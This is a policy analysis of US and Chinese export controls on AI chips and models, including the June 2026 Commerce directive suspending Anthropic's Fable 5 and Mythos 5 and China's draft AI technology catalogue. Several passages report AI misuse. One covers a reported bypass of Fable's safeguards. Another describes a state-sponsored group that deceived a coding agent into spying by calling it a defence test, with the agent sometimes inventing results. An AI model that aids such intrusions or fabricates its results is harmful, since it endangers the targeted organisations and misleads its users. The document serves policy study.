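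The November rule restricts honest foreign customers much less, because a data centre that serves only local companies can usually grow without a cap. But it depends on suppliers learning the truth about their customers. In American export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so an exporter cannot simply avoid asking. However, a supplier that asks sensible questions and receives convincing lies may still ship the chips lawfully.

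It can also be hard to tell where a company is headquartered. Stan describes Megaspeed as a Singapore company, while Johnson calls it Chinese. A Chinese entrepreneur can start a company in Singapore with no Chinese parent, hire engineers in Shanghai and rent chips in Johor. BIS expects suppliers to look for indirect ownership and control, but a small data centre lacks an intelligence agency's access and investigators.

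The Trump administration still treats some partners as risks. It introduced new licence requirements for chips in five countries and said it would watch for governments that tolerate evasion, with import restrictions among the possible penalties. In those five countries, it also trusts fewer foreign companies than the Biden administration planned to. Under Biden's Diffusion Rule, a Japanese cloud company could have applied for the most generous status and built data centres in Singapore. Now it needs a licence for chips there, while an American competitor is exempt. This helps American companies gain customers, but it gives Japan less reason to help enforce the policy.

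Licensing could also bring back the caps, even if BIS never publishes them. If officials approve 20,000 chips for Malaysia one year and refuse the next application, they have in effect set a limit. They could adjust it to evidence of smuggling more easily than they could adjust the caps in the Diffusion Rule, but Malaysian companies would not know what number to plan around.

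## Controls on AI models: the weights rule of 2025 and the Anthropic directive of 2026

Chip controls limit how many AI models a country can train, but anyone who obtains a finished model can run it with far fewer chips. The US government has tried twice to control the models themselves. In January 2025 BIS required a licence to send the weights of the most powerful models abroad, though it never enforced the requirement. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its two newest models without a licence, and the company switched them off for everyone.

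### The first control on model weights

The weights control was part of the AI Diffusion Rule. It had its own code on the Commerce Control List, 4E091, and covered the weights of models trained with 10^26 or more mathematical operations, according to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*. Performing 10^26 operations on Nvidia's H100 chips at 40 percent of their peak speed would take about 70 million chip-hours, or nearly four months with 25,000 chips. That is about 25 times the chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model. Training operations are convenient for a control list because developers can count them fairly easily, but they are only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is.

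The control did not apply to open-weight models, and BIS (2025) let the threshold for closed models rise as open-weight models improved. The rule exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best open-weight model on widely used benchmarks. If matching that model took 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would need no licence, even though it was well above the original threshold.

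Refusing a foreign laboratory a model achieves little when it can download an equally good one. For nonproliferation, however, a powerful free model increases the danger, and under this rule BIS would have responded by controlling less. A company could also escape the control by publishing its model's weights, much as publication had undermined the controls on encryption.

BIS required a licence to export the weights to any destination and presumed it would deny one for users based outside the United States and the 18 allies favoured by the Diffusion Rule. Allied companies, however, could store weights in most countries without a licence if they used secure facilities. Any connection through which all the weights could leak within six months had to be a narrow interface with a defined purpose, such as answering users' questions. A model with a trillion one-byte weights would leak in six months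 at about 63 kilobytes per second, far slower than ordinary home broadband.

In explaining the control, BIS again cited its concern that AI models could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction. It gave the example of a model trained on chemical or biological data that supplies instructions and helps to fix failed attempts. It also mentioned cyberattacks and mass surveillance.

Securing weights reduces the weapons danger, because a thief can remove a model's safeguards and run it unmonitored. But a non-expert who wants help with a weapon rarely needs the weights, and BIS left foreigners free to question the same models over the internet. The control would have done more to stop a rival government or company from copying an American developer's most expensive work. It therefore suited the leadership aim better than the one BIS emphasised.

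The deemed-export rule, which covers releases of technology to foreigners inside the United States, would have required American laboratories to get licences for many of their researchers. BIS therefore exempted permanent employees of companies based in the United States and the 18 allies.

Morrison Foerster reports that BIS removed 4E091 from the control list in its November 2026 rule. The Commerce Department had already used a much blunter method on Anthropic.

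### From release to shutdown and back

On 2 June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order on advanced AI and security. It set up a voluntary way for AI companies to work with the government on releasing frontier models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). On 9 June Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says US Has Lifted Fable 5 AI Model Ban*. Fable was the public version, with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos was more capable and exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

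At 5:21pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. He required the company to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any country, or to any "foreign person" wherever they were, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times (2026).

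Anthropic had no quick way to tell which of its users were foreign, so it disabled both models for all customers that night. Its older models stayed available.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, exempting a list of "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos. The partners were American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. Reddie (2026) reports that the exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Fable remained off limits, so the more capable model became available again first. This order makes sense if officials were mainly worried about who would use the models, since they could vet a short list of organisations but not the general public.

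The Commerce Department dropped the requirement for both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, the company had agreed to security commitments. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if Anthropic failed to keep them. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) said it was unclear what had changed to address the government's concern about foreign users in particular.

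### Two accounts of the danger

The dispute began when someone reported a way around Fable's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises a detailed version of the government's case given by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. In his account, a company that both Anthropic and the government trusted, reportedly Amazon, showed the bypass to officials, who asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic refused. Sacks said that the bypass made a cyber weapon usable and that the government had turned to export controls reluctantly. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's reckless response had led to the order (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

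The government also had good reason to worry about foreign intelligence services using American models remotely. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group that was using its coding agent to spy on about 30 organisations. The group had deceived the model by presenting the spying as a test of defences. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the model did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, although it succeeded against only a few targets and sometimes invented results.

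Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gave a very different account of the bypass. The company had reviewed a demonstration in which Fable found a few minor, already known software flaws. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass. Outside testers, including the American government and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), had helped probe the safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch. None had found a method that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities.

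Anthropic also argued that no developer can yet build perfect safeguards. It had tried to ensure that bypasses were either narrow or required extensive resources, and to detect attacks quickly. If the government recalled every model with a narrow weakness, the company said, developers would have to stop releasing new models.

The two sides disagreed about how much the bypass unlocked and whether Anthropic had responded responsibly. Outsiders cannot settle the first question without the technical evidence, which the government did not publish with its order. On the second, Anthropic's statement that night did not mention an earlier request to fix or withdraw the model.

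Later events give each side some support. Anthropic added a new safeguard, which suggests that the old ones could be improved, though the new one also blocks harmless coding requests more often. But Anthropic also said that researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing centre had examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the case for an emergency order looks weaker, though strong safeguards can still have a serious gap.

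Politics made the government's motives harder to judge. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking abilities. Treating Anthropic differently looks like favouritism if the danger came from those abilities in general, but much more reasonable if only Anthropic had a serious bypass and had declined to fix it.

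### Is answering a question an export?

Lutnick's first letter was an is-informed letter, the device the government had used to block the H20 chip in 2025. Such letters usually concern named customers, but the June letter covered nearly every foreigner in the world. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has regularly used is-informed letters to stop chip and equipment makers from supplying particular Chinese organisations.

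Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The first was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave this concern a factual basis, but calls a worldwide requirement on such grounds unprecedented. A Chinese agent could evade a ban limited to China by opening an account from Canada, but could also evade the worldwide ban by posing as an American. If the risk of evasion justified a worldwide ban, as a defender of the order could argue, it would also justify one on almost any useful online service.

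The second ground was ECRA's power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Congress attached procedures and the three-part test to this power. House members asked in a letter of 18 June whether Commerce had followed the required interagency and public notice process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). If he is right, Commerce can take a new technology off the world market in an evening without other departments checking whether the control makes sense.

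Both grounds also depend on Anthropic having exported something. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, it is unsettled whether a company exports anything when a foreigner sends a prompt and gets a reply. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that Commerce might have been controlling.

| What the control covers | Legal basis | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Strongest, since the weights are the technology itself | Affects foreign staff, but not ordinary users, who never receive the weights |
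| Dangerous answers | Arguable, if an answer contains information needed to use a controlled hacking tool | Depends on whether the company's filters can block those answers |
| All use of the model | Weakest, since access to online software has not traditionally counted as an export | Cuts off every foreign user |

The letter seems to have covered all use, which had the least support in law. This contradicted BIS's long-standing opinion that remote use is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. It also relied on a power that the Remote Access Security Act, still before Congress, was meant to create.

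The definition of "technology" posed another difficulty. It covers only information required for some other item, and Lutnick did not identify that item. Working code for attacking a computer might qualify, but help with a tax return would not. A blanket ban is therefore defensible only as a precaution, if Anthropic could not reliably stop the dangerous answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether it could.

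Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's authority. The government lifted the control less than three weeks later, which gave the courts less reason to resolve the question quickly.

### Which aim the directive served

Of the three aims, nonproliferation fits best. The government denied the models to users in Canada and Britain as well as China, and it ended the control once it was satisfied with the safeguards. A control meant to protect a technological lead would normally have exempted close allies. It would also have lasted until American developers had something better to keep for themselves.

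Nationality, however, is a poor guide to who will misuse a model. The licence requirement applied to a Canadian hospital's security team but not to a criminal with an American passport. Criminals in the United States lost access only because Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality. The order also covered only one company. If, as Anthropic said, GPT-5.5 could do the same things, a foreign hacker could switch to it.

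Lutnick's order had little to do with arms restraint. An official with that aim would have asked which countries might use the models for a military build-up and whether this would upset a regional balance. Lutnick cited the danger from adversaries' military intelligence services, but his order did not distinguish countries that threatened their neighbours from those that did not.

Officials nevertheless described the outcome as a success for American leadership. Benno Kass, a Commerce Department spokesman, told Fortune (2026) that the department had worked to keep the country "the global leader in AI while safeguarding our security". But for 18 days the order kept one of the leading American AI companies from selling its best products. It also shut out some of the researchers who might have been needed to repair them. BIS had avoided that mistake in 2025 by exempting permanent staff, but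 Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees only after two weeks.

### Allies and Chinese suppliers

AISI had helped test Fable before its release, yet British users lost the model along with everyone else. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the shutdown caused uncertainty among allies and weakened their cyber capabilities. A model that can find software flaws helps the people who fix them as well as attackers. Commerce restored Mythos to American defenders of critical infrastructure on 26 June, but a power company in Denmark or a bank in Japan would still have had to wait.

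Woodward and Rogoyski, two academics at the University of Surrey, argue that countries without a leading AI developer must now assume that Washington can withdraw access to frontier models within days, even from an ally. They recommend that such countries negotiate guarantees of access, run more models on computers within their borders, pool their resources and keep open-weight models as a backup. They avoid exaggerating the immediate danger, since most successful break-ins still exploit basic security failings. Their recommendations are sensible preparation for a longer shutdown, although this one was too short to show how much harm losing a frontier model does.

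Some people in the security industry argued that the shutdown helped foreign suppliers, because cheaper open models kept improving while Anthropic's were offline. The shutdown lasted eighteen days, which is too short to have made much difference to China's technical progress. Customers could also use Anthropic's older models or those of other American companies, so they had little immediate need for a Chinese supplier.

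The longer-term concern is more convincing, because a company that downloads an open-weight model doesn't have to worry that its supplier, or the supplier's government, will switch it off. Price may matter too. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the cost of long simulated cyberattacks at advertised prices. A full attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. V4-Pro got less far than the American models, but a foreign company with simpler needs might well accept a weaker model that can't be switched off.

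### Proposals for a standing review

The executive order of 2 June relied on voluntary cooperation. OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.6, on the day Commerce partly restored Mythos, was an early indication of how that could work. The company showed officials what the models could do and, at the government's request, released them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared. OpenAI called this a short-term step while it worked with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases".

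Such a process can catch problems before customers come to depend on a model. But companies know that an is-informed letter might follow if they decline a request, so their cooperation is only partly voluntary. They also have no published standard for what makes a model acceptable.

A few days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed a firmer system in which the government could block a frontier model if independent assessors found that it posed unacceptable risks, with protections against political favouritism. Rozenshtein likewise wants Congress to set standards and a defined process. Mayer Brown suggests a quicker step under existing law, in which BIS would identify the technical features that concern it and put them in a temporary category on the control list.

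A temporary listing would treat competing developers equally and let them know in advance which rules applied to them. BIS would still need a threshold, and the number of training operations would be a poor one for this purpose. A test of how well a model carries out cyberattacks would measure the danger more directly, but the results depend on how hard the testers try and whether they leave the safeguards on.

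A listing would also remain an export control, but the concern in June was only partly about exports. Officials wanted to know whether Fable's safeguards were good enough for the public to use it. An American criminal who gets around those safeguards is dangerous too, so a law on releasing frontier models would suit the problem better than a rule based on users' nationality. Congress could set deadlines for the review and require the government to give the company its reasons, at least confidentially.

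### How long denial can last

Even a good review process can only hold back models that somebody still controls. On 16 July 2026, about two weeks after Fable returned, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 27 July, and TechInformed confirms that it later did so under a custom licence. Once people download a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies, and users can often remove the developer's safeguards.

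*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how American and British government researchers tested K3 before the planned release of its weights. They used ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks in which a model has to turn a known flaw in the software behind the Chrome browser into a working attack. They also had K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

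| Measure | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable American models |
|---|---|---|
| Browser tasks in which the model gained full power to run its own code | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks in 10 attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |

K3 was therefore well behind, but ahead of GLM-5.2, which had been the best open-weight model at cyberattacks in June. K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench overall, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, and got six steps further through the network on average. Because K3 completed the attack once, the researchers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone gave it initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-protected company would be harder to attack. Ten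 attempts are also too few to give a reliable success rate.

The comparison may understate how useful K3 is to an attacker. The researchers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. A hacker who cannot get past Anthropic's safeguards might therefore do better with the weaker Chinese model.

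AISI estimates that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro performed about as well at these tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months. If the smaller gap also applied to the models Anthropic released in June 2026, an open-weight model would match them between October 2026 and January 2027.

That estimate could easily be too short. AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would match the unusually large advances that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April 2026. K3 came out three months after those models and never gained full control in the browser tasks. That result is consistent with a gap of four months, but also with a much longer one. Even so, these figures hardly seem to support a plan to deny other countries a particular level of hacking ability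 for many years.

A few months can still be valuable if defenders use them to find and fix flaws before attackers have equally capable models. The June order worked against this outside the United States, because it took Anthropic's best models away from foreign defenders about five weeks before K3 appeared. A better policy would give vetted defenders in allied countries early access while restricting everyone else. The 26 June exemption did this for American organisations, and Commerce could have added allied ones to the same list.

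Washington also had no equivalent of the June letter to use against Moonshot. It could force an American company to stop serving a model within hours, but it could not stop a company in Beijing from publishing one, which China's government was much better placed to do.

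## China's own export controls

China could in principle use its export-control system to stop a Beijing company from publishing an AI model. Officials built the system to meet China's duties under the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. By 2025 they were also using it in a trade dispute with the United States. In October 2026 they proposed controls on AI models, agents and computing clusters.

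### From treaty duties to the law of 2020

China joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1984 and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, and ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. Since the 1990s the government has issued six regulations on sensitive exports, covering chemicals, nuclear materials, nuclear dual-use goods, missiles, biological items and conventional arms, according to the State Council Information Office's white paper *China's Export Controls* (2021). The law firm Steptoe describes nonproliferation as the focus of these early rules.

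The Nuclear Suppliers Group admitted China in 2004, but the Missile Technology Control Regime did not accept China's application that year, even though China drew on the regime's control list when writing its own. Qiao-Franco, Creemers and colleagues, in a study for the Dutch government, explain that members of the regimes worried about China's own missile and weapons exports, while China considered its exclusion discriminatory. The white paper repeats that complaint, saying that no country should "abuse export control measures" or apply double standards to nonproliferation.

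China replaced this patchwork with a single framework in the National People's Congress' *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020), which took effect that December. Article 1 gives its purposes as "safeguarding national security and interest, performing nonproliferation and other international obligations". Later articles join national security and interest with "or", so officials can ban an export to a particular country for the national interest alone. Because the law doesn't define that interest, officials can pursue technological leadership without mentioning it. The American statute, ECRA, names technological leadership as a purpose.

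The law also gave officials new powers to control an unlisted item for up to two years while they decide whether to list it, and to put foreign buyers on a restricted list. A catch-all clause requires a licence for any unlisted item that the exporter knows, or should know, may endanger national security or interests, whereas the equivalent American clauses are tied to particular weapons or users. Article 48 authorises countermeasures against any country that harms China by "abusing export control measures".

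The Commerce Ministry made early use of the temporary power in 2023, when it put two-year controls on some consumer drones. A year later it replaced them with a ban on exporting any civilian drone that the seller knows is for military use. Qiao-Franco and colleagues attribute China's drone controls to the war in Ukraine. They add that the manufacturer DJI had announced restrictions before the government did, possibly to protect its sales in Western markets. The ban formally treats Russia and Ukraine alike, which makes it the closest to arms restraint of China's recent controls. China regulates purpose-built military drones, which it has sold to Gulf governments, under separate rules on arms exports.

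### The rare-earth notices of October 2025

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, some of which go into powerful magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. China refines more than 90 percent of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). In April 2025 China began requiring licences to export seven of the metals. On 9 October it announced controls on five more, along with battery materials, industrial diamonds and processing equipment.

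The most far-reaching of that day's announcements, *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), required foreign companies to get Chinese licences for trade between other countries. It applied to certain magnets, parts containing them, and "targets", the pieces of metal that chip factories use to coat wafers. A foreign company needed a licence to export one of these items if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of the item's value. For example, a $200 motor assembly with 20 cents' worth of Chinese rare earths in its magnets would need a licence to be shipped from Germany to the United States. The rule also covered listed items that foreign factories had made from Chinese rare earths using controlled Chinese know-how.

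Chinese officials can't inspect every motor factory in Germany, so the ministry relied on paperwork that travelled with the goods. Each seller had to give the next buyer a declaration that stated the goods' share of Chinese rare earths and passed on the duty to get a licence. A company that ignored the duty risked losing its supply.

The ministry would in principle refuse licence applications for exports to foreign military users, companies on its restricted lists and those companies' subsidiaries. It would also refuse applications for items destined for weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, or "improving potential military capabilities". It would consider case by case applications connected with making advanced chips, or with research on AI that had potential military uses. Exports for emergency medicine and disaster relief needed no licence.

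Most of these devices have a close American relative:

| | China's Notice 61 | American version |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign goods with controlled content | Licence from 0.1 percent of value | Licence usually from 25 percent, or 10 percent for a few destinations |
| Foreign goods made with controlled know-how | Rare-earth mining, refining, magnet-making and recycling | Chip design software and manufacturing technology, among others |
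| Subsidiaries of listed companies | Covered from 50 percent ownership, for items in this notice | Covered from 50 percent ownership, under a rule of September 2025 |
| Advanced chip factories | Case-by-case review from 14-nanometre processors or 256-layer memory, anywhere abroad | Mostly presumption of denial from 16- or 14-nanometre processors or 128-layer flash memory, in China |
| Military users | Refusal in principle for every foreign military | Extra licence requirements for certain countries, including China |

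The newsletter Geopolitechs calls the chip and AI criteria almost identical to the American ones, though the memory threshold is looser. CMS's *China tightens export controls on rare earths* likens the rule on Chinese know-how to the American foreign direct product rule. However, White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls* notes that the 50% ownership test seemed to apply only to items in this notice, and that it was unclear whether the ministry would extend it.

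The ministry's spokesperson said the ownership test was needed to counter evasion that threatened national security and nonproliferation, according to Mayer Brown (2025). Squire Patton Boggs reports that the government claimed foreign companies had illegally obtained rare-earth technology and supplied the resulting products to military users.

The refusals for weapons of mass destruction and terrorism serve nonproliferation. The refusal for foreign armed forces is different, because it covers Canada's navy as well as a government building an illegal missile. It favours no foreign country, but it falls short of arms restraint because China's own forces could go on using the same magnets. Its main effect would be to give China a military advantage.

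The AI clause is harder to interpret. It covers the listed parts and materials that go into equipment for AI research, not AI models themselves. The ministry didn't define "potential military uses", and almost any capable general-purpose model has some. The clause also overlaps with the rule refusing exports of items that improve military capabilities, so an official could apply either to the same American AI laboratory. That would be useful to a government that wanted room to bargain. The criteria for chips are clearer, and they cover the Taiwanese and South Korean factories that supply American AI companies. They would have let Beijing slow the growth of its rivals' computing power by restricting materials those factories need, much as Washington does by restricting chipmaking machines.

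### The suspension after Busan

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October 2025, and both governments then suspended some of their newest controls. China suspended Notice 61 on 7 November, according to ChemRadar's *Announcement No. 61 of 2025 of the Ministry of Commerce* (2025). The two parts about foreign-made goods had been due to start on 1 December and never took effect, so nobody found out how well they would work.

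The United States suspended its own ownership rule, the Affiliates Rule. BIS had published it on 30 September 2025, nine days before Notice 61, to stop listed companies from buying through subsidiaries that were not on the list. Both suspensions were to last a year.

Neither government let the controls return when the year ended. On 9 November 2026 China extended its pause by two months, as part of a broader suspension of tariffs and trade countermeasures, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) set the same end date for the American rule. By early December the position was as follows:

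| Measure | Introduced | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese licences for seven rare earths | April 2025 | In force |
| Notice 61 and five other Chinese notices | October 2025 | On hold until 10 January 2027 |
| Chinese near-ban on sending gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States | December 2024 | On hold until 27 January 2027 |
| Chinese ban on dual-use exports to American military users | December 2024 | In force |
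| Chinese ban on dual-use exports to 16 American organisations | April 2025 | On hold for two months from 10 November 2026 |
| American Affiliates Rule | September 2025 | On hold until 10 January 2027 |

China announced both the ban on supplying American military users and the near-ban on gallium and the other materials in the same 2024 notice. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms that China paused only the near-ban. This makes sense if the military ban is about security and the wider restriction is about trade. But gallium is easy to resell, so letting civilian buyers have it makes the military ban harder to enforce.

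The American suspension is at least as hard to explain on security grounds. If listed companies were evading controls through subsidiaries in September 2025, they could do so again from November. In its notice extending the suspension, BIS gave no evidence that the danger had fallen and offered no other reason. Each government had described its rule as a security measure and then bargained with it.

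### Algorithms, start-ups and AI models

China controls the export of know-how through a second system, a catalogue under its Foreign Trade Law. Companies may not transfer some of the listed technologies abroad and need a licence to transfer others. In August 2020, while the first Trump administration was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, Chinese ministries added technology for recommending content based on users' data to the catalogue. ByteDance then needed Beijing's permission to include TikTok's algorithm in a sale.

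In 2026 the government turned its attention to AI companies and their models. In April the state planning agency ordered Meta to undo its roughly $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, according to Hogue-Spears's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built*. The agency acted under a national-security review, so it didn't need to show that any listed technology had left China. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* reports that in July the Commerce Ministry consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) about limiting transfers of training data and foreign downloads of model weights. Under these limits, foreign customers could still have used the models online.

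On 16 October the ministries published a draft revision of the catalogue, MOFCOM's *Announcement No. 48* (2026). It would add 40 technologies, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. Companies could not export 14 of them and would need a licence to export the other 26. The banned technologies include AI that generates and mutates malicious code. They also include the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). AI tools that help find software flaws would need a licence.

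Consultation on the draft closed on 15 November, but one part took effect immediately. Until the final catalogue replaces it, anyone who sells or licenses a listed technology abroad, or transfers control of its Chinese owner to a foreigner, must first register the deal. Registering transfers of control would give officials early notice of another purchase like Meta's. By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had both registered to publish models and license them overseas, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026).

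The draft treats different ways of supplying a model very differently. Xie and Huang (2026), reporting the ministry's explanation for the state news agency Xinhua, describe these rules:

- Installing a restricted model on a customer's servers abroad is an export and needs a licence.
- Installing it on the Chinese company's own cloud abroad can qualify for an automatic licence.
- Publishing AI technology as open source can also qualify for an automatic licence, and technology already in the public domain is exempt.
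- Answering foreign users through an app, a website or a programming interface is not an export.

The last rule matches BIS's long-standing opinion on remote computing and lets Chinese companies keep their foreign customers. The ministry also promised extra help for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025. This approach pursues technology leadership by promoting exports, and it resembles the American programme for exporting complete AI packages.

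The ministry justified the AI controls mainly by the risk of misuse, saying that malicious-code technology could endanger national security and "common human security" if non-state actors obtained it. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) adds that Anthropic's Mythos had made Beijing more worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks. A complete ban on exporting such technology, to friends and rivals alike, fits the aim of nonproliferation well.

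The rest of the design fits it badly. Like the American weights rule of 2025, the draft lets foreigners query restricted models online. A developer could also apparently get an automatic licence to publish a tool for finding software flaws. The solar entries have even less to do with weapons. They include the engineering of production lines that make at least 30,000 tonnes of polysilicon a year, an industry China leads.

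The ministry also said it would remove technologies from the catalogue once they were no longer advanced, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026). That policy suits the aim of technology leadership rather than nonproliferation.

### Retaliation or settled policy

Many observers see China's controls as retaliation, and the timing supports this view. China's near-ban on gallium took effect on 3 December 2024, the day after BIS announced its controls on high-bandwidth memory. Its licensing requirement for seven rare earths followed President Trump's tariffs of April 2025, and Notice 61 followed the Affiliates Rule. Article 48 gives retaliation a legal basis, and Notice 61 copies American legal mechanisms so closely that it is obviously a reply to them. The two governments also suspended their newest rules together as part of a trade deal, which is hard to explain if China needed Notice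 61 to keep rare earths out of foreign weapons.

The opposing argument is that China has been building a permanent system and chooses convenient moments to use it. Qiao-Franco and colleagues write that the recent measures are "neither isolated nor ad hoc". The 2020 law came years before the rare-earth notices, and officials have been revising the technology catalogue since 2001. The ministry described the October 2026 draft as routine and not aimed at any country. A government would say that in either case, but the draft's contents give the claim some support. The draft includes entries on solar technology and gene therapy, and Washington had not recently restricted either, so there was no obvious American measure to respond to. China also published the draft during the truce, when it had promised restraint over rare earths.

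The controls China kept under the truce are better evidence of its motives than either government's statements. If the controls were only retaliation, China should have dropped them all when the United States made concessions, but it still required licences for seven rare earths and kept its ban on supplying American military users. However, a government planning to bargain again would also keep its strongest source of leverage, and the October draft appeared less than four weeks before the truce was due to expire. The evidence therefore doesn't fully distinguish between the two explanations.

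They are also compatible. Qiao-Franco and colleagues think the system's main purpose is to deter and coerce other governments, with industrial policy as a secondary benefit. On that view, China's settled policy is to maintain the ability to retaliate. This view fits the record best because it explains why China prepared the legal tools so early and why it applied and suspended particular controls so quickly. It also implies that an American concession can get a particular notice suspended but will not persuade China to give up the system.

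China's approach has some of the same drawbacks as the American one. Qiao-Franco and colleagues advise European governments to find other sources of rare earths, just as Chinese companies have looked for other sources of chips. The approach also weakens China's long campaign against the misuse of nonproliferation rules. Beijing justified Notice 61 partly on nonproliferation grounds, then suspended it as part of a trade deal. When a future control really is about weapons, Beijing will find it harder to convince other governments of that.

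## Proposals for a chip agreement and the US–China talks

The United States and China have suspended some of their newest export controls in return for concessions on minerals and trade, but not for limits on AI. Some researchers think chip controls could support such limits, because a government that controls the supply of advanced chips can set safety conditions for buying them. The two countries' presidents met three times in 2026 and discussed AI safety, and the United States tightened its chip rules three days before the last meeting.

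### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield (2024) proposed a Secure Chips Agreement in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Its members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that regulate frontier AI. The agreement would need the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which dominate the supply chain. Other countries could join by making their developers assess risks before the largest training runs, protect models from theft and accept independent tests. A new international agency would set the standards and check that governments applied them. Members could not use their own chips for training runs that were too risky.

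Outsiders would lose access only to the best data-centre chips and the equipment for making them. Belfield estimates that such chips make up less than 1 percent of high-end chips, so ordinary computers would be unaffected. Members would regulate their AI developers and in return could keep buying each new generation of chips. No "compute haven" could attract AI companies by offering weaker rules. Exclusion would be a serious threat because chips become outdated within a few years, which makes a stockpile a poor substitute for continued supply.

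The plan has four phases:

1. Companies give each advanced chip a unique identity and report every sale to a register. Reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start one.
2. The last recorded holder becomes responsible for a missing chip, and auditors make random checks.
3. Chipmakers build in security features, such as location checks, limits on connecting chips into clusters, or a lock that opens only when several parties approve a training run.
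4. Members stop selling large quantities of these chips to countries that have not joined or do not comply.

The first three phases would strengthen the existing controls even if nobody signed a treaty. The fourth would change their purpose. At present, nothing China does about AI safety affects which American chips it can buy. Under the agreement, a country's conduct would determine which chips it could buy, as it does under nonproliferation controls.

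However, Belfield expects the agency to consist of American allies, without China, because of US–China rivalry, Chinese anger about chip controls and Western fears of espionage. He argues that China could still regain access under the agreement by proving that it met the standards. That is more than the current controls offer, but China would have to seek approval from a body run by its rivals, under standards it had not helped to write. Beijing could reasonably see this as another way of keeping China behind.

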